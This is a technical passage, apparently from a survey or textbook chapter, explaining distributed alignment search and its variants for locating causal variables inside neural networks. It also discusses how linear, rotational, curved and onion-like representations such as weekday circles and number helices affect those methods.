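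A linear map typically works for the relation between country and capital but fails for the one between company and chief executive. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast, even though the model had learned both kinds of relation well. A model can therefore answer questions about a relation correctly without having a linear map for it, so good performance on a task is no reason to assume that the task's variables are encoded linearly. Frequency may not be what causes linearity, because common relations could differ from rare ones in other ways. Lee and colleagues regard the causal question as open.

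## How alignment search uses linearity to find the partition

Distributed alignment search (DAS) assumes that an algorithm's variables lie in separate linear subspaces at one place in the network. The cells of the partition are then blocks of coordinates in a rotated space, so a researcher can use gradient descent to look for the rotation instead of sorting neurons into cells.

### The procedure

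Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in their 2023 paper. It works like this:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer (and, in a language model, a position), and the number of coordinates for each variable. In a layer of 16 neurons, the first eight rotated coordinates might be for Left and the last eight for Right.
2. Start with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix R, which turns or reflects the space without changing lengths or angles.
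3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activation vectors h_base and h_source.
4. Multiply both vectors by R, replace one block of the base's coordinates with the source's, and multiply the result by Rᵀ, the transpose of R, which undoes the rotation.
5. Let the network finish its run from the new vector, and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
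6. Adjust R slightly so that the network gives the algorithm's answer a higher probability. Leave the network's own weights alone, and repeat with new inputs.

In symbols, the swap in step 4 is

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + Π R h_source].

Here I is the identity matrix and Π is a projector, a diagonal matrix with 1s on the diagonal for the coordinates in the chosen block and 0s elsewhere. The definition of an alignment uses the same letter for a different object, the partition of neurons. To swap two variables at once from two sources, we use one projector for each variable.

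Researchers set the block sizes by hand, and training adjusts only the rotation R. They can reserve any coordinates for Left, because R can rotate any direction onto the first coordinate. The number of coordinates they reserve can affect the result, so in practice they run the search several times with different sizes.

The AND network with the 20-degree rotation shows why gradient descent can find P's direction when a search over neurons could not. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping P should raise the weighted sum to 2. Swapping along a direction δ degrees away from P's gives a sum of 1 + cos 2δ. Swapping the first neuron alone means δ = 20 and gives 1.766, as before. At 10 degrees the sum is 1.940, and at 0 it is 2. Each small turn towards P's direction brings the output closer to the algorithm's, whereas a search over whole neurons has no intermediate steps. DAS minimises the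 cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer. It doesn't use IIA to guide the search because IIA only counts right and wrong answers.

We can also write the swap as

h′ = h_base + RᵀΠR(h_source − h_base).

The matrix RᵀΠR projects onto the subspace that the block represents, so the swap depends only on that subspace and not on the axes we choose inside it. A 16-dimensional rotation has 120 angles, but only 64 of them affect a swap of eight coordinates. The individual coordinates within a learned block therefore have no meaning of their own. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies more generally which changes of representation preserve an abstraction once its blocks are given.

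Learning only the subspace also takes less computation than learning a full rotation. Geiger and colleagues calculate that a full rotation of all the activation vectors in one layer of BERT would have about 15.4 billion parameters, while a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional vector needs only about 512 × 2. The benchmarks *RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), which compare methods for finding concepts inside language models, both learn only the k perpendicular vectors that span the block.

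### Equality and entailment

For the hierarchical equality networks, Geiger and colleagues represented each object by a random vector and used 1.92 million training examples. The networks also answered perfectly for objects they had never seen. Geiger and colleagues then trained R on 640,000 swaps for each of the three algorithms that solve the task. With 16 neurons in each layer and eight coordinates for each variable, the best of three runs reached these IIAs on the training swaps:

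| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and Right | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Chance is about 0.5. A rotation can therefore isolate Left and Right in the first layer, but not the identity of the first object. The later layers carry none of these variables, presumably because the network has already combined Left and Right. Small blocks did nearly as well. The IIA for Left and Right was 0.88 with one coordinate for each variable and 0.97 with two.

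The 0.90 for Left alone is surprisingly low. A rotation that separates Left and Right perfectly already contains a block that works for Left, so if both rows describe the same network, the search for Left should also have reached about 1.00. Gradient descent seems to have found a worse rotation in all three runs, so a low IIA can result from the search as well as from the network.

The second experiment used sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The first sentence entails the second, because every taxi is a car. In about half the pairs, a negation reverses the entailment. For example, people who are not playing sitars may still be playing instruments. The natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether there is a negation. Geiger and colleagues trained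 BERT to solve the task perfectly and searched the 768-dimensional activation vector of the special token from which it makes its decision. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, with 256 coordinates for each variable, the IIA was 1.00. The assignment of whole neurons closest to the learned rotation had an IIA of 0.51.

Geiger and colleagues then tested what the entailment block contained. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the block, to see whether half of its coordinates would carry the identity of one of the two words. They did, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The researchers conclude that the apparent entailment variable was really a pair of word identities. If a block holds both words, swapping it also swaps the relation between them, even if the network hasn't yet computed that relation. In the equality network, the same test on the block for Left scored only 0.51,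 so that block seems to encode whether the objects match rather than which objects they are.

The appendix leaves some doubt about the result for words, because it appears to describe source sentences that pair the base's first word with a new second word. The words in such a source already have the relation that the algorithm predicts after the swap, so a block that encoded only that relation could also have passed the test.

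### Learning the block sizes

A layer of a large language model has thousands of dimensions, and trying every block size is impractical. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the sizes learnable too, in a version called Boundless DAS. Each block has a movable boundary, and each coordinate has a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source. For a block that starts at boundary b₁ and ends at boundary b₂, the weight of coordinate k is

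sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β is a temperature. Suppose the block runs from 0 to 10. At β = 1, coordinate 9 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 11 a weight of 0.27. Moving the boundary slightly changes both weights, so gradient descent can adjust it. During training β shrinks towards zero and the weights approach 1 and 0. By the end, each coordinate is either in the block or outside it.

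Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say "yes" only if an amount of money lay between two given prices, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They considered four algorithms it might be using. The first checks whether the amount is above the lower price and leaves the rest to the final step. The second checks both prices separately. The third calculates the midpoint between the prices and measures the amount's distance from it. The fourth stores the whole price range as a single variable. They searched seven of the model's 32 layers, at every position from the first digit of the amount onwards.

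| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both prices | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Price range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The algorithms that compare the amount with the prices fit much better than the others, although all four would give the same answers. An IIA of 0.90 is higher than the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5–10% of the space. The two comparisons were clearest in the tenth layer, at a position shortly after the amount, and seemed to reach the final position later.

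The rotation also worked on inputs it was not trained on. Wu and colleagues trained it with the prices fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then used it unchanged with $2.51 and $5.51, and the IIA stayed at about 0.95. In tests of the algorithm with both prices, the IIA fell only to 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". As a control, they trained Boundless DAS on a LLaMA model with random weights. Its IIA reached up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, but dropped to zero in every transfer test. Transfer is therefore better evidence for a variable than a high score on the training task, although later research has described other ways a subspace swap can succeed misleadingly.

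*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also uses masks that gradually become binary to learn the rotation and the subspace size together, instead of searching over sizes manually.

### Choosing the position

Researchers still have to choose where in the text to apply Boundless DAS. They often try every option. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate intervention for every layer and position in its sentence templates. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of position with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork.

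The hypernetwork receives a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and can read the target model's activations for the base and source texts. It scores every pairing of a base position with a source position. During training, it blends activations according to these scores, but at test time it selects definite one-to-one pairs. It also produces a vector v and reflects a fixed starting subspace using the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv). The reflection keeps the subspace's basis vectors perpendicular, so the final step is an ordinary DAS swap. For example, with "Vienna is in" as the base and a text about Paris as the source, the hypernetwork selects the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris", and the swap makes the model answer "France".

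Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on the RAVEL benchmark with the language model Llama3-8B. A swap that targets a city's country should change the model's answer about the country but not its answers about other attributes, such as language. The benchmark score averages the success rates for changing the target attribute and preserving the others. HyperDAS scored 84.7, while an earlier version of DAS that always used the last token of the name scored 76.0. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation to train. These HyperDAS figures come from using a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity; a single hypernetwork for all types scored 80.7.

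A hypernetwork that can read the base text could inflate its score by detecting whether the question is about the target attribute and intervening only when the answer should change. Sun and colleagues therefore hid that part of the text from it. They also found that it often read a concept from one token of a name in the source but wrote it to a different token in the base. An alignment gives each variable one cell, which should be used for both. When they pushed the hypernetwork to treat the two texts alike, the average score fell to 76.9, mostly because it did much worse on verbs, though it did slightly better on cities than the unrestricted version. So for some kinds of entity, part of HyperDAS's success comes from treating the two texts differently, which an alignment doesn't allow.

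### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

A low IIA can also mean that the algorithm describes the network on only some inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. They used DAS with 256-dimensional subspaces to look for each number and each possible sum. Up to the fourth layer, they could find all three numbers separately, and by the eleventh only the total remained. In between, the partial sum that fitted best was X + Y, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and Z is not yet available at Y. But no partial sum fitted all the swaps, so the network seems to move from one step of the calculation to the next at different layers for different inputs.

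They therefore divided the inputs among several algorithms. For each algorithm, a program collects inputs on which swaps agree with the algorithm with at least the required IIA. Any inputs left over go to a trivial algorithm that only computes the final answer. The trivial algorithm always fits, so they measure the strength of an explanation by the share of inputs that the other algorithms cover. In a second task with 64 logical expressions, one pair of algorithms covered 88% of the inputs at an IIA of 1.00, while neither covered half on its own. The advantage of combining algorithms depends on requiring a high IIA, since at 0.8 each algorithm could cover every input by itself.

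To explain why an algorithm works on some inputs, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for a pattern in those inputs and use it to improve the algorithm. In their simplest example, GPT-2 computes (A and B) or C from three facts that are each true half the time. They searched for the final answer with DAS and found a partial match in the seventh layer, with an IIA of about 0.78. When they grouped inputs whose swaps worked in both directions, one group consisted mostly of inputs where "A and B" was false, which makes the final answer the same as C.

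This explains the score fairly well. Suppose the subspace carries only C. When the source's C is true, a swap always gives the right answer. When C is false, the answer is right only if "A and B" has the same value in the base and the source, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the 0.78 they found. A clean encoding of a simpler variable can therefore produce a score that might be mistaken for a blurred encoding of the answer. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect match for it. They also trained classifiers that could predict which group a new input would belong to, so the groups held beyond the original sample.

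### Why a rotation may not be enough

Even if every variable lies along a direction, DAS can fail because it uses only rotations, and so assigns variables to orthogonal subspaces. Two variables can take their values independently while their directions meet at any angle. The usual justification for orthogonality doesn't account for this. For example, Laird (2024) reasons in the course notes *Distributed Alignment Search* that an algorithm's variables must have orthogonal subspaces because the variables are independent.

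Let u and v be directions of length 1 for two variables a and b, with a cosine of 0.5 between them, which means they meet at 60 degrees. The network stores h = au + bv. If the source and base differ by Δa in the first variable and Δb in the second, an orthogonal swap along u gives

h′ = h_base + u[u · (Δa u + Δb v)] = h_base + (Δa + 0.5Δb)u.

The swap should add only Δa to a, but it also adds half of any difference in b. If we swap along the direction perpendicular to v instead, b's difference no longer affects the swap, and a gets the right value. But that direction isn't parallel to u, so the swap also changes b by −0.5Δa.

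These errors can make DAS fail completely, as in this variant of the AND network. The two hidden neurons are Y₁ = X₁ + 0.5X₂ and Y₂ = 0.866X₂, so the two inputs lie along directions 60 degrees apart. The output neuron computes Y₁ + 0.577Y₂, which equals X₁ + X₂, and outputs 1 if this exceeds 1.8. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping P should give P = 1 and Q = 1.

| Swap | P | Q | Sum | Output |
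|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along P's direction | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Perpendicular to Q's direction | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Best direction of all | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 0 |
| With a general linear map | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With only two dimensions, each variable gets one, so the first three rows include the best result any rotation can achieve. DAS can't reach an IIA of 1.00 even though the encoding is perfectly linear and the algorithm is correct.

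The last row replaces R with an invertible matrix W that doesn't have to preserve angles:

h′ = W⁻¹[(I − Π)W h_base + Π W h_source].

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) write DAS in this form in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and Geiger and colleagues also note that the map need not be orthogonal in principle. For this network, W gives the coordinates P = Y₁ − 0.577Y₂ and Q = 1.155Y₂, which recover the two inputs exactly. The map reads P with the vector (1, −0.577) and writes it along (1, 0), whereas an orthogonal swap has to read and write along the same direction. Park and colleagues' distinction between the direction that measures a concept and the one that changes it therefore applies here too.

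Geiger and colleagues keep R orthogonal so that the search involves rotation and not scaling, though scaling a coordinate is harmless because the inverse map undoes it after the swap. A general linear map is more powerful because it can also shear, which changes the angles between directions, but shearing has two drawbacks. First, it enlarges the search. With n dimensions and a block of k, an orthogonal swap has k(n − k) free parameters and a general linear one has twice as many, so there are more ways to find a match by chance. Second, it can push activations far from their usual values. An orthogonal swap never moves the base by more than its distance from the source, but a general swap can magnify that distance by a factor of up to 1.15 if the directions have a cosine of 0.5, and up to about 7 if the cosine is 0.99.

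Rotations are therefore a reasonable first choice when the directions are nearly perpendicular. If the cosine is 0.1, only a tenth of the difference in the other variable carries over, which is often too little to change an output that depends on a threshold. But if a rotation gives an intermediate IIA, we should try a general linear map before concluding that the encoding is curved.

### More concepts than dimensions

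Under superposition, no invertible map can give every concept its own axis. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) illustrates this with three concepts that share a plane. Their three values can't correspond one-to-one with points with only two coordinates.

A linear map can isolate a concept only if the concept's direction lies outside the span of all the others. Suppose the plane in which A and B lie along u and v also contains a third concept C, with direction v − u. This direction also has length 1 and is 60 degrees from v. A linear coordinate for A must be zero along the directions of B and C. Those two directions span the plane, so the coordinate is zero everywhere, including along A's own direction.

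A layer with n dimensions therefore has room for at most n variables in its partition. Superposition causes a problem even for an algorithm with only two or three variables. The alignment can put all other concepts in the leftover cell, but under superposition their directions overlap with the variables' blocks, so swapping a block also transfers part of those concepts.

How much this matters depends on the inputs. A swap transfers only differences between the source and the base, so a concept with the same value in both adds no error. In a narrow task such as Alpaca's price comparison, most concepts probably change little. In varied text, many concepts change at once, and their small overlaps with the variable's direction can add up. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so an unrelated concept that changes by one unit adds an error of about 0.016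 to a swap along a single direction. If 1,000 such concepts change, the typical error is √1000 × 0.016, or about 0.5, which is half the difference between the two values of a yes-or-no variable. A rotation that works perfectly on a narrow task may therefore fail on a broader one, even though the variable's direction is the same.

Sparse autoencoders can get around the limit on the number of cells. These networks encode an activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstruct the vector from that list. Each concept can then have its own entry, but the encoding is no longer an invertible change of coordinates, because most settings of the longer list are not the encoding of any activation vector. The encoding is also non-linear, since it sets weak features to zero to remove the overlap from other concepts. Reading a concept accurately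 may therefore require a non-linear map even when the concept lies along a direction.

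## The view that some variables are curved or non-linear

In the examples so far, every concept had a direction, and rotations failed only because the directions were not orthogonal or there were too many of them. But some concepts do not seem to lie along a single direction. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers along a helix, and small networks that store a whole sequence of tokens in the same directions at different scales. Only the last prevents us from giving each variable its own subspace, though all three are often cited against the linear representation hypothesis.

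### Three different claims

People who call a concept "non-linear" may mean that it needs several dimensions, that its values lie on a curve inside a linear subspace, or that no linear subspace separates it from the other variables. Only the last of these is a problem for DAS.

To see why, suppose that a layer's activation vector is

h = V f(a) + g.

Suppose an activation vector is Vf(a) + g, where f maps the value of a variable a to k numbers, V is a matrix with k linearly independent columns that places those numbers in activation space, and g is the rest of the vector. However curved f is, an invertible linear map can give the variable its own k coordinates, as long as g stays in a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the span of V's columns. Swapping those coordinates replaces the base input's f(a) with the source input's, and doesn't require knowing f. If the two subspaces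 are perpendicular, a rotation is enough.

For example, let a be −1, 0 or 1 and let b be 0 or 1. A network could encode them in any of these ways:

| Activation vector | Values of a lie on | Coordinates to swap for a |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | a line | the first |
| (a, a², b) | a parabola in its own plane | the first two |
| (a, b + a²) | a parabola in a plane shared with b | none |

In the last row, a base with a = 0 and b = 1 gives the vector (0, 1), and a source with a = 1 and b = 0 gives (1, 1). Swapping only a should produce (1, 2), the vector for a = 1 and b = 1. Swapping the first coordinate produces (1, 1) instead, which changes b from 1 to 0. No linear map separates the two variables, because any coordinate that depends on b also contains a², and adding a multiple of a can't cancel a² at both 1 and −1. The non-linear map that subtracts the square of the first coordinate from the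 second does separate them.

A curve therefore causes trouble only when something else varies in the dimensions it occupies.

### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) described the best-known curved concepts in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They first had to rule out that a two-dimensional feature is just two separate one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or parts that are never active together, as separate directions for different dog breeds would be. A circle does not split in either way. For example, if a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0, its vertical coordinate must be 1 or −1, so the coordinates are not independent.

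Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored features by how nearly irreducible they were. They grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions. The clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively by this score, and in each the values formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

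They then looked for tasks that use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a linear map from the five directions in which the activations varied most (the top five principal components) to points on a circle. They moved the point for the day in the prompt to the position of another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that only the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this changed the model's scores for the possible answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation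 vector, and usually more than replacing only the five components. When they moved the point to other positions inside or outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

This is an edit to a two-dimensional linear subspace. A swap along one direction would fail. With a base at (1, 0) and a source at (0, 1), swapping only the horizontal coordinate gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which represents no day. Swapping both coordinates gives the source's day. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and say their paper's title means only that one dimension is not enough.

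### Seven days or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral 7B represents times between the seven days of the week, which the days' circular arrangement alone does not show. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation for "Monday" towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the angle encoded time continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but drew a different conclusion. Explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time lay outside the weekday plane, along an axis 88 degrees from it.

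Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards its neighbour. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A step of the same size along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the plane moved the prediction about 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Time of day thus has its own direction, and position on the ring barely affects the predicted hour.

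The gaps between days on the ring also stay empty when the day is uncertain. In prompts that named one day as usual and another as occasional, as the odds of the two days became more even, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring along the line from one of the days, instead of around the ring from one day to the other.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at the second layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the earlier study's intervention in a late layer, where activations map almost directly onto the output. The stepwise pattern is weaker evidence for seven separate states than the test with clock times, because part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names. Weekdays are also discrete,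 so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

A swap works whether the days of the week are represented as seven separate points or as a continuous ring, because it copies the source's point. But setting the activation in the plane by hand to a point between two days may produce an activation that represents nothing in the model.

The same paper reports a less obvious problem for swaps. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered across the weekday plane, typically lying 0.65 times the ring's radius from their average. Replacing the day in each excerpt with every other day showed that the preceding text mostly shifts all seven points together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. The plane therefore carries some information about the context as well as the day. A swap between two natural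 sentences would transfer both, but this would not show in templates that differ only in the day.

### Numbers on a helix

The helix comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accuracy. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers varied partly along a line, so that larger numbers lay further along it, and partly in cycles that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line with these cycles and one of length 100:

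h = C B(a), where B(a) contains a itself and, for each T in {2, 5, 10, 100}, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

The matrix C has nine columns, one for each entry of B(a). On the cycle of length 10, both 7 and 17 are at (−0.309, −0.951), because they end in the same digit. They differ in the linear entry and on the cycle of length 100. With one cycle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four cycles a generalised helix.

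This formula has the same form as V f(a) above. The dependence on the number is curved, but C places the whole curve in a linear subspace of at most nine dimensions. Whole numbers need only eight, because the sine for T = 2 is always zero. DAS could therefore swap one number for another without being given the sines and cosines, as long as nothing else varies in those dimensions.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a problem and replaced the activation for its first number with the helix's prediction for a different number. They measured how much this raised the score (the logit) of the correct answer for the new number. For comparison, they also substituted the new number's real activation, that activation's first nine principal components, circles without the line, and a polynomial in a. The table gives the best result over all layers for addition and five other tasks.

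| Task | Helix | Principal components | Circles | Polynomial | Real activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

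The helix preserved most of the information required for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain its success. But the principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, which suggests that the activations contain some structure the formula leaves out. Using principal components requires no assumption about the curve's shape, only that a nine-dimensional subspace contains the relevant information. This weaker assumption can be enough to locate the number, even when the helix is the wrong curve.

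Besides locating the variable, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose how the model computes with its curve. In their algorithm, called the Clock, the model adds numbers by adding angles. For example, on a dial with ten positions, moving 8 steps forward from 7 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. In their account of GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the final position, and several layers of neurons then build the helix of the sum.

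In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) cite Gurnee and colleagues' 2025 study of counting as one of many that find concepts laid out along curves. They say researchers have done little to show what part this geometry plays in a model's behaviour.

### Finding curved variables with DAS

Feucht and colleagues applied DAS to a task where circular representations should matter most. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is six months after August?", and similar ones about weekdays and hours. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model's accuracy was 82% for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. They searched for three variables at the last position in the prompt: the starting month, the offset and the answer. The best subspaces had eight dimensions for months and weekdays and sixteen for hours.

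Just before the neurons of layer 18, swaps isolated the starting month and the offset with an IIA above 95%. Immediately after those neurons, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and after layer 18 the IIA for the answer reached 100%. The model therefore seems to combine the inputs in that layer. DAS found linear subspaces for all three variables, although months are a standard example of a concept with circular geometry.

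The circle was a poor guide to the algorithm. Feucht and colleagues found it at the position of the starting month in every layer, but at the last position they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the layer where they had located the answer itself with DAS. If the model computed the answer by rotating around a circle of months at layer 18, it would need the circle earlier.

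The model adds ordinary numbers. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When the answer's subspace was copied from a question about months into a plain addition problem, the model output the sum, 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases combined, and never output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the patched model gave different numbers for them. The cycles that matter at layer 18 have lengths such as 2, 5 and 10, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, rather than 12.

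The 100% IIA for the answer was correct but incomplete. A subspace that encodes the sum also determines the month, so it passes a test for the month even though it distinguishes 3 from 15. A better choice of algorithm revealed the difference without a non-linear map.

These results also qualify Engels and colleagues' findings. Moving a day around the circle at its own position can change the answer because later layers read the starting day from it, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model adds by turning the circle. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and Mistral 7B might do the calculation differently.

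### Several tokens along one direction

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks in which subspaces fail for a different reason. These networks read tokens one at a time and store everything they have read in a single activation vector, called the hidden state. Their task was to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then repeat them in order. The variables are the positions in the sequence, and their values are the tokens.

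A toy version shows how such a network can store two tokens in one number. Each token is either A, with value +1, or B, with value −1. The network multiplies the second token's value by 0.4 and adds it to the first token's value.

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| A, A | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| A, B | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| B, A | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 |
| B, B | −1 − 0.4 = −1.4 |

The sign of the sum gives the first token, because the second is too small to change it. After outputting the first token, the network subtracts that token's contribution, and the sign of the remainder gives the second. For the sequence (A, B), it reads A from 0.6, subtracts 1, and reads B from −0.4. More tokens can be added at scales of 0.16, 0.064 and so on. This works for any ratio below 0.5, because all the later tokens together are then smaller than the current one. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation,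 because the network peels off one layer at a time.

To replace only the first token of the base (A, B), stored as 0.6, with the first token of the source (B, A), stored as −0.6, we need to get (B, B), stored as −1.4. But a line has only two subspaces, the line itself and the single point at zero. Swapping the line gives −0.6, which changes both tokens, and swapping only the point at zero leaves 0.6. Stretching the line doesn't help, since both tokens stretch together. Subtracting the old token and adding the new one at the right scale does work, and gives 0.6 + 1 × (−1 − 1) = −1.4. To change the second token instead, we would use a scale of 0.4, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 1.4, the number for (A, A).

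In this example, the network adds the tokens' vectors, and there is no curve. The failure has the same source as in superposition, except that here the directions are identical. Only the decoding is non-linear, because the network has to decode the first token before it can decode the second.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 dimensions, and these networks repeated 95% to 100% of sequences perfectly. They then tried three kinds of edit. The first used a form of DAS that learns both the rotation and how many coordinates each position gets. The second used the same method with variables for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third, the onion edit, learns a vector for each token and a scale for each position. The table shows the share of edits after which the network output exactly the intended sequence.

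| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The comparison between single tokens and the onion is not quite fair, because the subspace edit changed about half the tokens at once, while the onion edit changed only one. But the edits for pairs also changed only one token, and they failed just as badly in the two smallest networks.

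Csordás and colleagues tested whether DAS had missed a linear encoding in such small networks by training networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. Without that feedback, a network can't remove stored tokens layer by layer, so it has to store them in another way. With 64 dimensions, these networks still solved the task, and subspace edits for pairs succeeded 95% of the time, so DAS can find linear encodings in a space of that size. The control is less convincing at 48 dimensions, where these networks learned the task less well and no edit worked reliably.

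Non-perpendicular subspaces can also make a rotation fail, but they are unlikely to be the cause here, because a linear probe can read from directions that meet at any angle and still recovered only 1% of sequences on the 64-dimensional onion networks. A small non-linear network recovered 4%, and a probe built to decode and subtract one token at a time recovered 97%.

The networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the hidden state, help explain the difference. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, the gates for different coordinates close sharply at different positions, so each token has its own coordinates. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates close gradually and in step, so each token is stored at a smaller magnitude than the one before. An onion representation requires distinguishing only 30 token directions, rather than the 270 combinations of token and position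 that separate storage requires, and small networks benefit more from this saving.

The onion edit succeeded 94% of the time in the largest networks, which store the tokens in separate subspaces, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion representation. The case for a non-linear encoding in the small networks depends on the linear methods failing there and succeeding in the control.

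### What the counterexamples refute

Lee and colleagues, who credit the distinction between the strong and weak versions of the hypothesis to Smith (2024), list the circle, the helix and the onion together as counterexamples to the strong version, which says that all features have linear directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark also present their helix as evidence against the strongest form. They are right if "direction" means a single line. Engels and colleagues, however, separate two claims in the hypothesis: that each concept lies along a line, and that an activation vector is a sum of a few active concepts. The circle contradicts only the claim about lines. They propose replacing it with a sum of low-dimensional features,

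h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …,

in which each feature is irreducible and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. As in ordinary superposition, there may be many more features than dimensions.

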